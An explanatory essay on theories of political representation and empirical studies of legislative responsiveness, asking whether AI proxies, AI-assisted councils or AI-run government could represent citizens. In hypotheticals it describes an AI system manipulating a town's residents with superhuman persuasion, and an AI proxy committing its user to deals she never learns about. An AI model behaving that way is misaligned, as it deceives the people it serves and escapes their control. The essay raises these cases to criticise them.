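# Can democratic representation govern a world shaped by superintelligent AI?

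## What is democratic representation, and why does superintelligence put it in question?

Political representation means acting in public decisions on behalf of people who are not present. A member of parliament, for example, does this for the people of a district. In a representative democracy, citizens choose their representatives, nearly always by voting, and can replace them later. Almost every modern democracy works this way, because a country's population is too large to meet in one place and most people are busy with other things.

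Most theorists start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Pitkin defines representation as making present something that is not literally present, and she accepted that this is nearly a contradiction. The represented must be absent, or nobody would need to act for them, but they must also be present in some sense, or the person deciding would simply be their ruler. Her answer was that a representative acts in the interest of the represented, "in a manner responsive to them". A king who governs kindly but never has to ask what his subjects want fails that test, however well they do under him.

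Any case of representation has several parts. When an MP questions a minister about fishing quotas, the MP is the representative, and the represented are the MP's constituents, including those who voted for someone else or didn't vote. The MP might represent their opinions, their interests or their experience of the fishing trade, and theorists disagree about which should count. The audience is the minister, the rest of the chamber and anyone who later reads the record. The MP's question also leaves something out, because one question can't include everything that tens of thousands of people think.

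In a 2024 account summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that someone can become an informal representative merely because an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even if the group did not choose them and they do not know they have this role. This mechanism does not require the spokesperson to be human. If officials read an AI system's summary of public comments and call it "what residents think", the system is already speaking for residents who did not choose it.

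### Authorisation, accountability, responsiveness, legitimacy

Four terms describe what ties representatives to the people they act for. Britain's change of prime minister in July 2026 illustrates all of them.

Authorisation is the act by which people give someone the right to decide for them. British voters did this at the 2024 general election. They chose their MPs and gave the Labour Party a large majority, which made its leader, Keir Starmer, prime minister.

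Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to people who can judge them and impose consequences, including removal. On most days that the House of Commons sits, MPs can ask ministers to explain a policy or defend a department's actions, and the official record prints every answer, as UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Questions* sets out. Voters can remove politicians less often, and the next general election is due by 2029. Before then, an MP's constituents can force a by-election if 10% of them sign a petition, but only after the MP has received a prison sentence, a suspension from the House or a conviction over expenses claims.

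Responsiveness is the degree to which decisions change when the views or interests of the represented change. Labour lost heavily in local elections in May 2026, and many of its MPs then demanded that Starmer go. He announced his resignation on 22 June, according to ABC News' *Why Britain is getting a new prime minister without a general election* (2026). Voters had shifted, and the MPs' choice of leader shifted with them. (A stricter test would ask whether the government's policies moved as well.)

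Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions, and it is the hardest of the four to see in action. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer with the backing of 349 of Labour's 401 MPs and no general election. ABC News reported that four of the six previous prime ministers of the decade had also reached the office through a party contest. Citizens who dislike this route, or every decision Burnham makes, are still bound by his decisions because the rules of British government let a majority party change its leader. Legitimacy is different from making good decisions, since a general who seizes power may run the hospitals well without having any right to do so. It is also different from public belief that a government has the right to rule.

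### From royal summons to elections

Representation and democracy have separate origins. The citizens of ancient Athens ruled themselves in person, and their language had no word for representation. Medieval kings developed the practice for their own convenience. In the autumn of 1295 Edward I of England, at war with France and expecting an invasion, ordered his sheriffs to send two elected knights from each county and two elected men from each city and borough to Westminster. They had to bring "full and sufficient power" to bind their communities, so that a lack of authority would not hold up business. *Three Summonses to the Parliament of 1295*, from the Internet History Sourcebooks Project, gives the text. Edward told the archbishop of Canterbury that what affects all should be approved by all, but attendance was compulsory. In the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *Power over the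 most Powerful*, the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis compares early representation to jury duty because it was an obligation long before it was a right.

The summons kept its 1295 form, including the "full power" clause, until 1872, according to History of Parliament's *A new beginning?* (2019). In France, Castile and Poland, by contrast, many delegates came with orders only to hear and report. This left their communities freer, but Boucoyannis points out that nationwide assemblies in these places did not survive into the modern period. Accounts differ on why the English assembly lasted. According to UK Parliament, kings needed taxes for war, and it slowly became accepted that those who paid must consent through their representatives. Boucoyannis puts more weight on justice, because taxes were occasional while people brought petitions to the king's court all the time.

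Democrats adopted representation late. In the English Civil War of the seventeenth century, and again in the revolutions of the eighteenth, they argued that a large nation could govern itself through representatives if enough people could vote. Many of their opponents liked representation because it kept ordinary people at a distance from power. So a body can be representative without being democratic, as Edward's parliament was. An AI system that spoke accurately for a population would also be representative but undemocratic if that population had no say over it.

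### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including politics and persuasion. No publicly known system meets this definition. The most discussed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco think this may be only months away, and that some there already see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

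AI's progress is clearest in mathematics. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 377 further results, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found over months of work with Anthropic's model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, had been open since 1859 and was the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. Language models have also become useful for more political tasks. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon 2025), a review of research on AI and representation, cites evidence that they can draft consensus statements that win wider support in a group than statements written by people.

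The Riemann proof bears on representation because of how people came to trust it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and the release is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the proof is correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. These checks do not explain the proof,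 as Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so mathematicians know that it is right but do not yet understand why.

Mathematicians can live with that for a while, because everyone agreed beforehand on what the proof had to show and a computer can check whether it does. But no one has a vetted statement of what would be good for a town, and no program can certify that a policy achieves it. If a superintelligent adviser reached its recommendations by reasoning as long and strange as Alpöge's proof, citizens would have much less basis for trusting them than the mathematicians had for trusting the proof.

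Superintelligence would weaken the usual case for representatives. People appoint them partly because they lack the time to follow every decision, and this reason would matter less if an AI system could attend every meeting on a citizen's behalf. People also hope that representatives will have better judgement than their own, or at least better advisers, but a superintelligence would have better judgement than any minister. The remaining reason is control, meaning that the people who live under a decision can demand an explanation and remove whoever made it. This control works only if they can understand the explanation and if the people they remove actually made the decision.

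Alignment does not fill the gap by itself. An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct match what those it serves intend or value, whoever they are. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, and still puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. That figure rests largely on gut estimates, as the source acknowledges, so it isn't reliable. But the argument doesn't depend on it. A system perfectly aligned with one person would serve that person, which leaves open how everybody else gets a say.

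### One data centre, three ways of deciding

Suppose a company wants to build a large data centre on farmland at the edge of a town of 30,000 people. It would pay a lot of local tax and use a lot of water and electricity. Builders want the work, but the families next to the site want quiet at night. Some residents don't mind the building but object to what its computers are for. Today an elected council would hold hearings, read a report from its planning staff and vote, and the councillors would face the voters later.

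AI could assist that council and leave the decision with it. Suppose 4,000 residents send in comments. An AI mediator, which summarises or reconciles the views of people who take part themselves, sorts the comments and drafts terms that both the builders and the neighbours might accept. Another system estimates how the site would affect the water supply in a dry summer. The councillors question all this and vote, and residents know whom to blame. But the councillors may stop questioning what the systems produce. Rymon describes how people who oversee automated systems tend to approve the output without checking it, and gradually lose the skill needed to challenge it.

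Whoever sets up the tools also has power over the result. If a council asks residents only how to landscape the data centre, it won't learn whether they want it. Rymon notes that during France's Yellow Vest protests in 2019, the government and the protesters ran rival online consultations on the same company's software. The government's version limited people to four themes and didn't let them debate. The protesters' version had eight themes, let people argue and vote, and ranked proposals by popularity.

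A different arrangement gives each resident an AI proxy, a system that speaks, bargains or votes for that one person. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents that know their users' preferences could take part in public deliberation and lawmaking that people lack the capacity to handle themselves. A nurse who works nights and has never been to a planning hearing could send her proxy to all of them. It could negotiate with thousands of other proxies over, for instance, a cap on summer water use and a fund to soundproof the nearest houses. Much would depend on whether the proxy had full power or could only hear and report, a distinction Edward I would have recognised. If it needs her approval for a deal, she still decides, with help, but if it can commit her, it is her representative in the full sense and she may not find out about the data centre until construction begins.

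Under AI-run government, AI systems make binding public decisions without needing human approval for each. Here the town would have handed planning to such a system. Before deciding on the permit, the system might consult every resident at length, which no council has ever managed. Its decision would take effect without a human signature, and might well be better than the council's. Rymon, drawing on earlier research, is sceptical about automating choices like this one because automated decision systems need clear, stable objectives and a run of similar cases to learn from. A town considering its first data centre has neither. A superintelligence could probably cope with the lack of similar cases. The lack of a clear objective is harder to fix, because someone has to decide how much quiet nights are worth against lower local taxes, and residents disagree about that for reasons that more intelligence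 does not remove.

In practice, these arrangements will be hard to tell apart. A council that has adopted the AI system's recommendation every time for ten years is still formally a council that AI assists. Distinguishing it from AI-run government would require a close look at whether the councillors could refuse a recommendation and whether they would know when to.

### What "adequate" means

An arrangement for making public decisions is adequate if it can perform the functions that justify representation at least as well as the feasible alternatives. These functions are different from the familiar features that serve them. A town hall hearing, for example, is a feature whose function is to let people whom the data centre would affect make their case before anyone decides. Representation also has to give people equal standing in the decision, get a divided town to an outcome that the losers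 have some reason to accept, and let residents correct or remove whoever decides badly. An arrangement could do all of this without the hearing, or perhaps even without the council. Keeping every ceremony of elected government does not guarantee that any of these functions is performed.

Both sides of the debate should compare councils as they are, or as reform could plausibly make them, with AI systems as someone would actually build, own and maintain them. It is too easy to compare an imagined flawless AI with a real council, with its tired part-time members and empty public gallery, or an ideal parliament with a chatbot that makes things up.

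One arrangement also won't necessarily perform every function best. The proxies might give the night nurse her first hearing on a planning matter but leave her with nobody to vote out when the noise starts.

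## What are representatives supposed to represent?

A councillor in the town has to vote on the data centre, and most people in her ward have told her to vote against it. She has read the planning report and thinks the tax revenue would help them more than the noise would hurt them. She has never worked nights, so she finds it hard to judge how the noise would affect someone who sleeps during the day. Many residents had no opinion until a campaign group started calling them "the forgotten east side". Political theorists disagree about which of these facts should decide her vote, because they disagree about what a representative represents.

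### Wishes or interests

A delegate follows constituents' expressed wishes, while a trustee follows their own judgement of what is good. Bristol's voters heard both positions on 3 November 1774, just after electing two members of parliament. Henry Cruger told them that his will should give way to theirs. Edmund Burke, the writer and politician, said he would listen to their opinions with respect and then vote as he thought right.

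The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, as the thinker most closely associated with the delegate position. He fits it imperfectly, since he also hoped that elected representatives would refine the public's views. Burke conceded the best argument for delegates in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*: if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail. Much of the data centre decision is a matter of will. Voters would lose sleep to the noise and the councillor wouldn't, and she has no special expertise on whether quiet nights matter more than lower taxes.

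Burke argued that government depends on reason as well as will, so it makes no sense to fix the decision before the discussion, or to have one group hear the arguments while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, draws the conclusion. Distance matters less now that anyone in Bristol can watch a Westminster debate live, but instructions given before a debate still cannot take account of what emerges during it. Suppose the company admits at the hearing that its site will need twice as much water as it first stated. Residents instructed the councillor before they knew this, and a strict delegate would have to follow those instructions even though they concerned the original proposal. She could ask residents again, but not for every amendment.

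Burke's own career poses a problem for the idea of representatives as trustees. He supported freer trade with Ireland against the wishes of Bristol's merchants, and by 1780 he had annoyed the city so much that he could not win there. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which he kept until he retired in 1794. A modern editor of Burke's speech suggests that he may well have been right, and the voters wrong, on the issues that divided them. Even if he was, a trustee who is sure he is right and owes his seat to a patron is hard to distinguish from a well-meaning ruler.

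Trustees also need to know what people's interests are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, scholars have no agreed definition of interests that researchers could measure, and many political scientists study expressed preferences instead. Under the philosopher Brian Barry's modest definition, a policy is in someone's interest if it increases their opportunities to get what they want, whatever that may be. This at least stops a trustee from deciding that residents ought to want different things. Pitkin thought the delegate and trustee views were each partly right. In her view, a representative must exercise judgement but must not be persistently at odds with the people she acts for. Burke failed that test in his last years representing Bristol. The test is less helpful to a councillor who has to vote next Tuesday and has never clashed with her ward before.

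### Rehfeld's three choices

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thinks this whole dispute is badly framed. In *Representation Rethought* (2009) he argues that "delegate or trustee" runs together three separate choices:

- whose good the representative seeks, that of the whole community or that of a part, such as her ward
- whose judgement she relies on, her own or someone else's
- how far she responds to sanctions, usually the prospect of losing the next election.

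With two options for each, there are eight kinds of representative. Burke sought the good of the whole nation, relied on his own judgement and accepted that voters might vote him out for it. The textbook delegate is his opposite in all three respects. But a councillor in her final term might follow her ward's instructions on principle, although nobody can punish her any more. Another might care only about her ward and watch the polls closely, but rely entirely on her own judgement.

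These choices are even easier to separate when AI is involved. A councillor who always adopts an AI system's recommendation may be seeking the good of the whole town, but the judgement she relies on is neither hers nor her constituents', so none of the usual terms for representatives describes her. An AI proxy that follows the night nurse's wishes to the letter relies on her judgement, as a delegate would. Whether it responds to sanctions depends on whether she can switch it off or replace it.

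### Mansbridge's four forms

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge described four forms of representation in *Rethinking Representation* (2003), drawing on research into how American legislators deal with their constituents.

The most familiar form is promissory representation, in which candidates make promises and voters later check whether they kept them. In anticipatory representation, legislators try to predict what voters will approve of at the next election, regardless of what the legislators promised at the last one. A councillor who expects residents to be used to the data centre in four years might vote for it now. She would also have good reason to spend those four years trying to change their minds.

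Gyroscopic representatives follow their own principles and common sense and, like a gyroscope, hold their course when pushed. Mansbridge (1999) gives an example in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* In 1981, when the Illinois legislature was about to vote on a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women, she asked a rural legislator how he knew what his constituents thought of it. He replied that they had grown up and worked the same way he had, so they felt the way he did. Voters control such representatives mainly by choosing whom to elect.

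In surrogate representation, legislators speak for people outside their districts who share a cause or a background with them but cannot vote for them. An aide to Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Texas, said Leland had to be the Black congressman for the entire Southwest.

Only promissory representation meets the usual criteria of accountability, but Mansbridge considers all four forms legitimate. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, she defends choosing representatives who already want what their constituents want. Constituents then put their effort into selecting representatives rather than monitoring and punishing them, though representatives still owe them explanations.

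This is close to what people hope for from an aligned superintelligence. They would rely on its having the right aims, because they might not be able to threaten it with defeat at the polls. But voters choose gyroscopic representatives partly by cues, such as an accent, a church or a familiar way of talking about work, which are informative because a person's background is hard to fake. Politicians do try. Mansbridge retells the story of Gerald Ford, who tried to eat a tamale in Texas to show Mexican American voters that he was like them, and failed at it. An AI system could easily produce any accent or manner, so voters could learn nothing about its aims from these cues and would need other evidence.

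### Experience and perspective

Descriptive representation means being represented by people who share one's background or experience, or resemble one in other ways. For example, a councillor who had worked nights would know from experience how noise affects night workers. Pitkin opposed relying on descriptive representation because she thought people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like.

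The political theorist Anne Phillips answered her with four arguments, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Members of a disadvantaged group gain confidence from seeing people like themselves in office. Their presence there partly makes up for past injustice. These representatives also raise interests that others have overlooked. Finally, including them draws more people into politics and strengthens the legitimacy of democratic institutions. Only the argument about overlooked interests concerns what a representative conveys. The other three are about how society is affected by who holds power, so they would apply even if a well-informed outsider would have cast the same votes.

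Mansbridge gives a good example of an overlooked interest. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill in the US Senate. It renewed a patent held by the United Daughters of the Confederacy, an association of women descended from Confederate soldiers, on a design featuring the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected so forcefully that enough colleagues changed their votes to defeat the amendment. Delegate theory can't explain this, because her voters had given her no instructions and she had probably never mentioned the subject in her campaign. Nor did she have to fear electoral punishment, since nobody would have noticed if she had let the amendment pass. A trustee might have done the same, but the other senators were just as free to use their own judgement and none of them acted. Mansbridge calls interests like this uncrystallised,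 meaning that parties have not yet organised around them and candidates have not taken positions.

She thinks like should represent like only in some circumstances. When a legislature only has to add up votes, a right-handed member who fears losing left-handed voters will serve them well. Shared experience matters more in discussion, where nobody knows beforehand what will be relevant. It matters most where past mistreatment has left people distrustful. Some of the evidence she cites fits this. Claudine Gay found that Black constituents were more likely to contact their representative if that person was Black. When Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women, she found no such effect.

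Descriptive representation puts people who resemble a group in office, but they may not see themselves as acting for that group. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had more women in its legislature than any other state. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers, and most of the women did not see themselves as acting for women. Resemblance can also make voters less watchful. One Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that Black voters were so loyal to incumbents that they hardly checked on a member's performance.

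Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, was wary of treating members of a group as if they were all alike. She pointed out that a Latino representative might speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. She distinguished interests, which affect how people's lives go, from opinions, which include their values and priorities, and from social perspectives, which show in the questions people think to ask. The night nurse might ask when the data centre tests its backup generators, a question that might not occur to anyone else at the hearing. Another nurse on her shift could share that perspective and still want the data centre, because her brother is a builder.

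People can share a perspective without sharing a conclusion, which makes Young's account attractive but also creates a difficulty. Mansbridge gives the example of two Black congressmen, William Gray and George Crockett. Gray chaired the House Budget Committee and did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget. Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. She argues that Congress represented Black Americans better with both men in it than it would have with only one. That seems right for debate, but a debate ends in a vote, and knowing someone's perspective does not tell you how they should vote.

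### A constituency that the claim helps to create

Everyone discussed so far assumes that constituents already have wishes, interests or experiences for a representative to find. In *The Representative Claim*, the political theorist Michael Saward (2006) thinks delegate and trustee theories both make this mistake. He argues that politicians have to portray a constituency, perhaps as hard-working, angry or left behind, before they can say what its interests are, and that someone else could always have portrayed it differently.

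Saward breaks a claim to represent into five parts. A maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object. The object is related to a referent, and the maker offers the claim to an audience. In the data centre case, the campaign group is the maker and its chairwoman is the subject. The object is "the forgotten east side", and the referent is the actual households east of the railway line. The audience might be the council or the households themselves. The distinction between object and referent is important because the object is only a portrayal of those households.

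Such a claim can silence people, because a council that has already heard from "the east side" may see no need to ask other residents there. But it also gives them something to argue with, since a resident can say that she lives on the east side and would welcome the data centre. Audiences can also reject a claim altogether. Saward's example is Michael Howard, who led the Conservatives into the 2005 British election portraying the public as deeply worried about immigration. Saward thinks the result did not bear this out. The example is weaker than it looks, since people who agreed with Howard about immigration may have voted against him for other reasons.

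*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, by the philosopher Thomas Fossen, traces the general idea at least as far back as Thomas Hobbes, who claimed that the people exist only through the sovereign who represents them. Research on opinion makes the idea persuasive now. Lisa Disch (2011) starts from findings that people's preferences depend heavily on context. These findings trouble scholars who expect a democracy to respond to preferences that citizens already hold. Disch thinks the fault lies with that expectation rather than with citizens. In her view, representatives mobilise people and help to form their preferences, and the test of legitimacy is what she calls reflexivity. Roughly, this means that the system as a whole lets people notice how it is shaping their views and object to it.

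If representatives help to make their constituencies, though, it becomes hard to say when they have represented them badly. Saward, in *Making Representations*, answers that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Suppose an AI system spends a year talking to each of the town's 30,000 residents, learns what persuades each one, and convinces 80% that they are a forward-looking town that wants data centres. If acceptance were enough, this would be excellent representation. The claim's legitimacy therefore depends almost entirely on the conditions, such as whether residents heard anyone argue the other side and whether they could have rejected the claim. A system with superhuman powers of persuasion would make those conditions much harder to meet than an ordinary campaign group usually does.

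### When votes on parties and votes on issues disagree

Even if everyone in the town had settled opinions and the council knew all of them, what the town wants could still be unclear. Suppose two parties, X and Y, are fighting an election over the data centre, the local tax rate and a new bypass, and take opposite sides on each. The town has five groups of equal size, and the table shows which party each group agrees with on each issue.

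| Group | Data centre | Local tax | Bypass | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | Y | X |
| B | X | Y | X | X |
| C | Y | X | X | X |
| D | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| E | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Majority** | **Y, 3 to 2** | **Y, 3 to 2** | **Y, 3 to 2** | **X, 3 to 2** |

Each group votes for the party it agrees with on most issues, so party X wins the election by three groups to two. But if the town held a referendum on each issue, party Y's position would win all three referendums. This is the Ostrogorski paradox. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt constructed it in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had complained in 1902 about elections that mix many issues. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) treats it as a conflict between a representative procedure, which counts supporters of parties, and a direct one, which counts supporters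 of policies.

This happens because party Y's support is concentrated in groups D and E. Nine of the table's fifteen opinions favour Y, but six of those belong to D and E, which would have voted for Y with fewer. The six opinions favouring party X are split evenly among groups A, B and C, and two per group is just enough for X to win all three.

Under the referendums, groups A, B and C, who make up 60% of the town, would lose on two issues out of three. A majority would be unhappy with most of what majorities had decided, a result that theorists call Anscombe's paradox. This makes it hard to say that the referendums give the true answer and the election distorts it.

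Letting the town vote on whole programmes wouldn't help either, at least if people weigh the issues equally. XXX is party X's full programme, with one letter per issue, and YYY is party Y's. XXX beats YYY, as the election showed. But any programme that contains an X loses to the same programme with that X changed to a Y, because the two differ only on that issue and Y has the majority on every issue. So XXY beats XXX, XYY beats XXY, and YYY beats XYY, which completes a cycle because XXX beats YYY. Each of these votes goes three to two. None of the eight possible programmes can beat all the others.

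Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters disagree with the majority on most issues, can occur only if votes are fairly close on average. More than half the voters must each be in the minority on more than half the issues, so more than a quarter of all opinions must be minority opinions. This is impossible if majorities average at least three-quarters. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites this condition and another, that the paradox cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than about 41% of the issues. The example meets neither condition, since the majorities are only 60% and groups A and B differ on two issues out of three.

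Real voters also care about some issues much more than others. In *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, the political scientist Lee Drutman describes a case in which three groups, each a fifth of the electorate, each care about a different issue and agree with a party only on that issue. The party wins 60% of the vote, although 80% of voters oppose it on each issue. Drutman calls this minorities ruling over a majority. It could equally be a reasonable bargain, in which each group gives way on issues it cares little about to win on the one that matters most to it. Separate votes on each issue would give weak and strong preferences equal weight.

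Drutman also looked at US survey data from before the 2024 election, on abortion, healthcare, immigration and the attack on the Capitol. About 27% of voters agreed with the Democrats on all four and 15% with the Republicans. When he bundled the issues together, the Democrats' lead shrank to 54% against 46%. They were still ahead, so this was not a full Ostrogorski reversal, and he chose the four issues himself. He proposes more parties, so that voters have more bundles to choose from.

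An AI system could collect better information about what matters to people. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that some voting advice websites, such as Smartvote, already ask users how important each issue is to them. But the town would have to decide how much a strong feeling should count against a larger number of weak ones.

### What an AI system would have to do

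| What a representative should represent | What an AI system would have to do | Is this prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed preferences | Predict preferences | Yes |
| True interests | Estimate welfare | Partly |
| Shared experience and social perspectives | Convey experience | Mostly not |
| A constituency that the claim helps to create | Build a constituency | No |

Working out what a person wants is a prediction task because someone can check the answer by asking the person. Researchers have begun to test AI proxies this way. But these predictions cover only what each person wants, so even perfect predictions of all fifteen opinions in the table would not settle whether party X or party Y should run the town.

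To estimate welfare, the system first makes predictions, such as how much sleep people near the site will lose. It then has to weigh that sleep against other people's tax bills, which is not a prediction because no later observation would show that it had weighed them wrongly.

Conveying experience is harder to classify. A system that read every amendment would probably have spotted the Confederate flag in 1993 before any senator did, so prediction may well be able to notice overlooked interests. But Moseley-Braun also spoke from her own life, which helped her persuade other senators. An AI system could accurately report how Black Americans were likely to feel about the flag, but it would be passing on other people's experience. Even perfect predictions would not let a group long kept out of power see one of its own members exercise it.

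With constituency-building, prediction can even mislead. A system that predicts residents' opinions and also talks to them every day can become more accurate by learning more about what they think, or by nudging them towards what it expects them to think. Its accuracy wouldn't show which had happened, so someone would have to examine how residents formed their opinions and whether they had heard from anyone who disagreed with the system.

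## What do elected representatives represent in practice?

To compare AI fairly with politicians, we need to know how politicians behave. Political scientists have studied this for more than sixty years, mostly in the United States, where legislators vote in public and parties leave them some freedom. Nearly all of these studies compare what politicians do with the preferences people express in surveys, so a conscientious trustee could score badly.

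### Congressmen and their districts in 1958

*Constituency Influence in Congress* (Miller and Stokes, 1963) became the model for later work. Just after the 1958 election, the research team interviewed members of the House of Representatives from 116 districts, their opponents in the election and just under 2,000 constituents. The team ranked districts by opinion on social welfare, foreign involvement and civil rights for Black Americans, ranked members by their votes, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly, while 0 would mean that a district's opinion did not help predict its member's votes.

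The correlation was nearly 0.6 on civil rights, about 0.3 on social welfare, and effectively zero (-0.09) on foreign involvement. The opinion estimates were noisy because only about 17 constituents were sampled per district, and such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

A district can get its way because it elected someone who already agrees with it, or because its representative fears losing and votes the way they think the district wants. On civil rights, the second reason mattered more. Members knew roughly where their districts stood, and their perceptions of district opinion explained more than twice as much of the link between opinion and votes as their own attitudes did. On welfare, their own attitudes mattered more, and on foreign policy many simply followed the president. The same member could therefore act much like a delegate on one issue but not at all on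 another.

Members had this fear even though voters knew little about them. Almost half of those who voted had read or heard nothing about either candidate, and only about 3% of comments about candidates concerned legislation. Yet more than four-fifths of the members who faced an opponent thought their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result. They were partly mistaken, because the constituents they met were unusually interested in politics. But they also knew that a rival could use an unpopular position against them. Brooks Hays of Arkansas lost his seat that year to a write-in candidate because voters thought him too moderate on civil rights. Every voter the team interviewed in his district had heard of both men.

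Civil rights is the strongest evidence that representatives respond to voters, but it is uncomfortable evidence because most Black citizens in the South could not vote in 1958. Southern members of Congress who feared losing votes were mainly responding to white voters. A study that measures only how closely politicians follow opinion can therefore rate a system highly even when it excludes people.

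### Do voters move politicians or just choose between them?

*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) tested whether competition for votes pulls candidates towards the voters. It used House elections from 1946 to 1995, concentrating on those that one party barely won. Luck largely decides such races, so districts that Democrats barely won should be much like those they barely lost. But the winning party then has an advantage in the next election. Democrats who had barely won went on to win the next election about 48 percentage points more often than Democrats who had barely lost.

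If voters affect policy, this head start should pull both parties' next candidates to the left, because the Democrat can be more liberal and still have a good chance of winning, and the Republican has to compete. Democrats and Republicans from these evenly divided districts differed by about 48 points on a 100-point scale of liberal voting. Multiplying that difference by the 0.48 increase in the Democrat's probability of winning gives an expected gap of about 23 points in the following term if the candidates did not move. The actual gap was about 21 points, so there is no sign that they did.

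In *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?'*, Button repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods and got the same results. So an evenly divided district tends to get a liberal or a conservative rather than someone in between. This makes the bundling of issues into parties a more serious problem, since voters have little power to adjust the bundles. But the study measures overall liberalism, so members may still give way on a single issue their voters feel strongly about, as many did on civil rights.

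### Whose preferences predict policy?

The best-known study of unequal influence, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examines what the whole federal government does. It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, recorded which powerful interest groups took sides, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

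On its own, middle-income people's support for a policy change predicted its adoption reasonably well, with a coefficient of 0.64. In a statistical model that also included affluent people's support and interest groups' positions, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other influences held neutral, a change that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18% chance of adoption, and one that four in five supported had about a 45% chance. Middle-income support made almost no difference to the chance of adoption.

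These results don't prove that the United States is an oligarchy, though some news outlets reported that they did. Households at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so many of these "elites" were couples with two good salaries. Gilens and Page think the truly rich have even more influence, which is plausible, but their data can't show it. The full model also explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies passed. Since affluent and middle-income people usually wanted the same things, average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence" and are not reassured by it.

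In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the rich (also defined as people at the 90th percentile) and the middle agreed on 89.6% of them. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87 times, a split that chance could easily produce.

That result overstates the middle's influence, however. A group also wins when a change it opposes fails. Most changes fail, and the middle opposed change more often than the rich did. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted about a third of the 185 proposals regardless of who backed them, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. Branham and colleagues also report adoption rates, which avoid this problem. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich wanted and 26%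 of those that only the middle wanted, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Adding the poor, at the 10th percentile, makes the pattern clearer.

| Groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 24% |
| Poor only | 70 | 19% |
| Middle only | 24 | 38% |
| Rich only | 91 | 38% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20% |
| Poor and rich | 16 | 31% |
| Middle and rich | 97 | 34% |
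| All three | 881 | 40% |

Some of these groups of proposals are small, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But proposals that only the rich wanted were adopted almost as often as those everyone wanted, while proposals that only the poor and the middle wanted were adopted no more often than those nobody wanted. The rich did not always push policy to the right. For example, they prevailed over the middle on access to the abortion pill RU-486.

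The last row may matter more than any of this, because it shows that most changes that all three groups wanted did not happen within four years. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. They attribute much of this to the many opportunities to block legislation in the American system, which also help stop changes that nobody wants.

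*The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work overstated the influence of the affluent. When their party's voters and the rich disagreed, senators generally sided with their party's voters. This fits the study of close House races, in which the winner's party greatly affected how the district's member voted.

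### How well do politicians know their voters?

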